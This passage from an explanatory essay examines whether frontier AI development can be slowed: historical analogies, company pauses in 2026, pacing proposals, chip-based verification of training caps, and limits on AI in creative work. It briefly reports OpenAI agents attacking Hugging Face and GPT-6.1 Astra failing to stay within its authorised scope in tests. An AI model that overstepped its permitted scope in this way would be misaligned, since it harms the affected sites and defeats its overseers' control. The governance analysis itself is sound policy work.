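| Cloned humans | Few people and no large industry | Hidden until somebody talked | Specialists, eggs and many pregnancies |
| Supersonic airliners | A few governments and rich travellers | Audible for miles | Billions of dollars and an aircraft industry |
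| British spinning machines | Every competing manufacturer | One emigrant among thousands | A skilled worker's memory |
| A new frontier model | Several rich companies and at least two governments | The building is visible, its purpose is not | Billions of dollars and thousands of chips |
| A published image model | Millions of people | Invisible | A file and a graphics card |

Demand for new frontier models is as strong as it was for spinning machines, but a frontier model is almost as expensive to build as an airliner, so restraint is at least conceivable. Once a model is published, every factor in this comparison favours the people who want to keep using it.

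Governments can break a treaty they have signed when violations are hard to see. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and went on developing them in secret. By contrast, *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) says that everyone observed the voluntary moratorium biologists declared on some genetic experiments in the 1970s. That pause was brief and was replaced by safety guidelines, and the scientists involved knew one another.

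### What the companies did in 2026

The year tested restraint several times, under commercial pressure and mostly without any law. In 2023 more than 30,000 people had signed a letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to Shaastra, and no leading developer stopped. By 2026 some of the companies were stopping things themselves, though for short periods:

| Who and when | What stopped | What carried on |
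|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The release of GPT-6 Astra, which began on 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its existing services, with GPT-6.2 on offer by late November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller experiments and product releases |

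The first two followed serious incidents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Reuters, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a finished product, but users had a higher-numbered model within about two months. OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and complains that the company was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept to comparable standards.

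Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had moved pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding the models' abilities to safety and related work, and that the company would extend the delay if unhappy with its progress by January.

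Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company's share prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month in October among the risks to investors. Since a false statement there would carry legal risk, the blogger accepts that something was delayed. Anthropic still released new versions of its models on 22 September and 9 November. The criticism is fair about verification, but an earlier delay probably hurt Anthropic more. Amodei says the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and lost much of a lead of several months.

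Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that under the revised policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI made a similar exception in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that also publishes on AI risk, OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them. Both policies make restraint depend on what competitors do, much as in Grace's table, and companies have mostly paused when they could do so without losing much.

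In July, 1,386 employees of these companies had written in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Two months later, the heads of the companies came closer to endorsing a slowdown. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They agreed on the principle but not on a number, and Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

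Six companies joined a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, but it does not limit the speed of AI development either. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they set deadlines to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors could make later promises easier to check, which the 2023 letter did not do.

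### How much delay, and who has to join

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for federal law, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. According to Tech Trenches, he wants every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In September he had hoped that an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, would greatly reduce the risk.

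Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. A report that Fudan University summarises takes a similar view of pauses by one laboratory, and proposes that the leading laboratories in several countries stop together, under conditions that outsiders can verify.

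The best-known attempt at such a deal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. The United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its own bombs, but the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who draw the lesson for AI that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one nation's lead. American proposals to slow down together while keeping export controls on chips face that objection. The review also reports a more hopeful reading, that the arrival of a powerful technology briefly makes ambitious agreements possible.

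### Checking a limit through the chips

A limit on training would be easier to check than most promises about software, because a large run needs equipment that is hard to hide. Suppose governments capped a single run at 10^26 calculations, the figure California uses in its 2025 law on frontier models. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second at best and might average 40% of that, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. Then

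10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 700 watts a chip, and with the same allowance for cooling and other equipment that Stanford HAI uses, the site would draw about 50 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that, and so would the neighbours.

Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. AI Impacts notes that a half-built nuclear reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a model may look just like one updating a search engine. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a log of the training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of the logged training to check that it produces the recorded weights. They would also have to track chips from the factory, so that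 nobody could build a secret cluster. This tracking is feasible only because so few firms make advanced chips.

They would not have to check every chip. The illegal run of 29,000 chips would occupy about 0.17% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI estimated for the end of 2025. If inspectors examined k chips at random during the run, their chance of hitting at least one involved would be

1 − (1 − 0.0017)^k

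which reaches 95% at about 1,800 chips. The calculation assumes a complete register of chips and honest fingerprints, and both would be hard to achieve across rival countries.

A cap on compute also allows more capable models over time as methods improve, so regulators would have to keep lowering it to hold ability constant. 80,000 Hours compares this to limiting a car's fuel while engineers keep improving the engine. Tracking chips isn't enough to enforce Amodei's waiting period, which depends on what a company uses its finished model for. Only somebody inside the company could observe that, so his plan relies on the embedded evaluators. OpenAI instead proposes shared thresholds based on ability, measured mainly by perplexity combined with other tests. Developers would have to show that they can monitor a model before they go further. These thresholds would account for improvements in methods,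 but only if companies reported their models honestly.

Looking for large training runs does little to control models that people already have. Making pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 involves no training run and draws a few hundred watts at most. Fine-tuning a model on one author's books, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, also takes too little computing to detect. To enforce a ban on existing models, governments would have to search private computers.

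Most people who want a slowdown aren't asking to withdraw existing models. 80,000 Hours points out that developers could stop building anything stronger tomorrow and everyone could go on using today's chatbots. Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals concern future models and how fast they arrive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and proposes a long global moratorium during which people could run only systems that pose minimal risk, so hosts might have to withdraw some existing chatbots. There would be little reason to restrict a model that only draws pictures, and under the proposal the list of permitted activities is expected to grow as understanding improves.

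### Rules against AI in creative work

Artists and the organisations that pay them can abstain from generative AI without any treaty, and their reasons are often different from fear of superintelligence. Georgia Tech compares avoiding generative AI to veganism, with objections to the electricity and water it uses and to training on the work of amateur and freelance creators whom no trade agreement protects. Grace's examples of coordination without agreements also apply here, such as the rule against wearing Victorian clothes to the office, which almost everyone follows although nobody enforces it.

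The strongest written rules came out of strikes. The Writers Guild of America stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which AI output did not count as source material, so a studio couldn't give a writer an AI draft and pay only for a rewrite. Studios could not require writers to use AI, but writers could use it with the studio's consent. The actors' union won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers, and a right to notice and bargaining when a producer wanted to replace an actor with a wholly artificial one.

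Both contracts protected people's pay and credit but left studios free to use generative tools. In 2025 Netflix said it had used them to show a building collapsing in its series *El Eternauta*, and had finished the sequence ten times faster than with ordinary effects. The contracts bound only the companies that signed them, so they did not cover a film-maker working alone with a video generator.

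Publishers and platforms can refuse AI work only if they recognise it. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in under three weeks, alongside some 700 legitimate ones. Its editor could spot the machine-written ones because they were bad. Spotting AI prose has become much harder now that fine-tuned text can get past detectors, so a ban depends largely on the honesty of the people submitting work. Sellers can also take refused work to another business. Getty Images banned AI-generated pictures in 2022, while its competitor Adobe Stock accepts them if contributors label them.

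The best data on the effects of platform rules come from music. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported that about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrived every day, a third of all new uploads. Deezer labels the tracks it detects and doesn't recommend them, and they made up about 0.5% of listening. Up to 70% of that listening was fraudulent, done by programs that play tracks to collect royalties. The policy evidently hasn't discouraged people from making AI music. It may have kept the audience small, but nobody knows how many people would have listened if Deezer had recommended the tracks, and most new songs by humans also find few listeners. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't tell AI songs from human ones, so listeners who want to avoid AI songs have to rely on the label. Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, went further in January 2026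 and banned music made wholly or largely by AI.

Copyright law discourages fully automated work by making it hard to own. American courts have held that a work needs a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the leading challenge, from the computer scientist Stephen Thaler. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that ordinary prompts do not give a person enough control to count as the author. Anyone may therefore copy a purely AI-made picture, which is a serious drawback for a film studio that depends on exclusive rights. The drawback is less serious when people add something of their own. The Office has registered hundreds of works that contain AI material, protecting the human contribution, such as the writing or the arrangement of pictures in a comic.

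These rules give a studio a reason to keep writers and artists involved, but none to stop using AI. No published study appears to have measured whether they have reduced the amount of AI-made work. The rules also vary between countries. A Beijing court recognised copyright in a picture made with Stable Diffusion in 2023, because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. British law has protected computer-generated works since 1988, although the government has considered dropping that protection. A company can therefore still get copyright in AI-made pictures in some countries.
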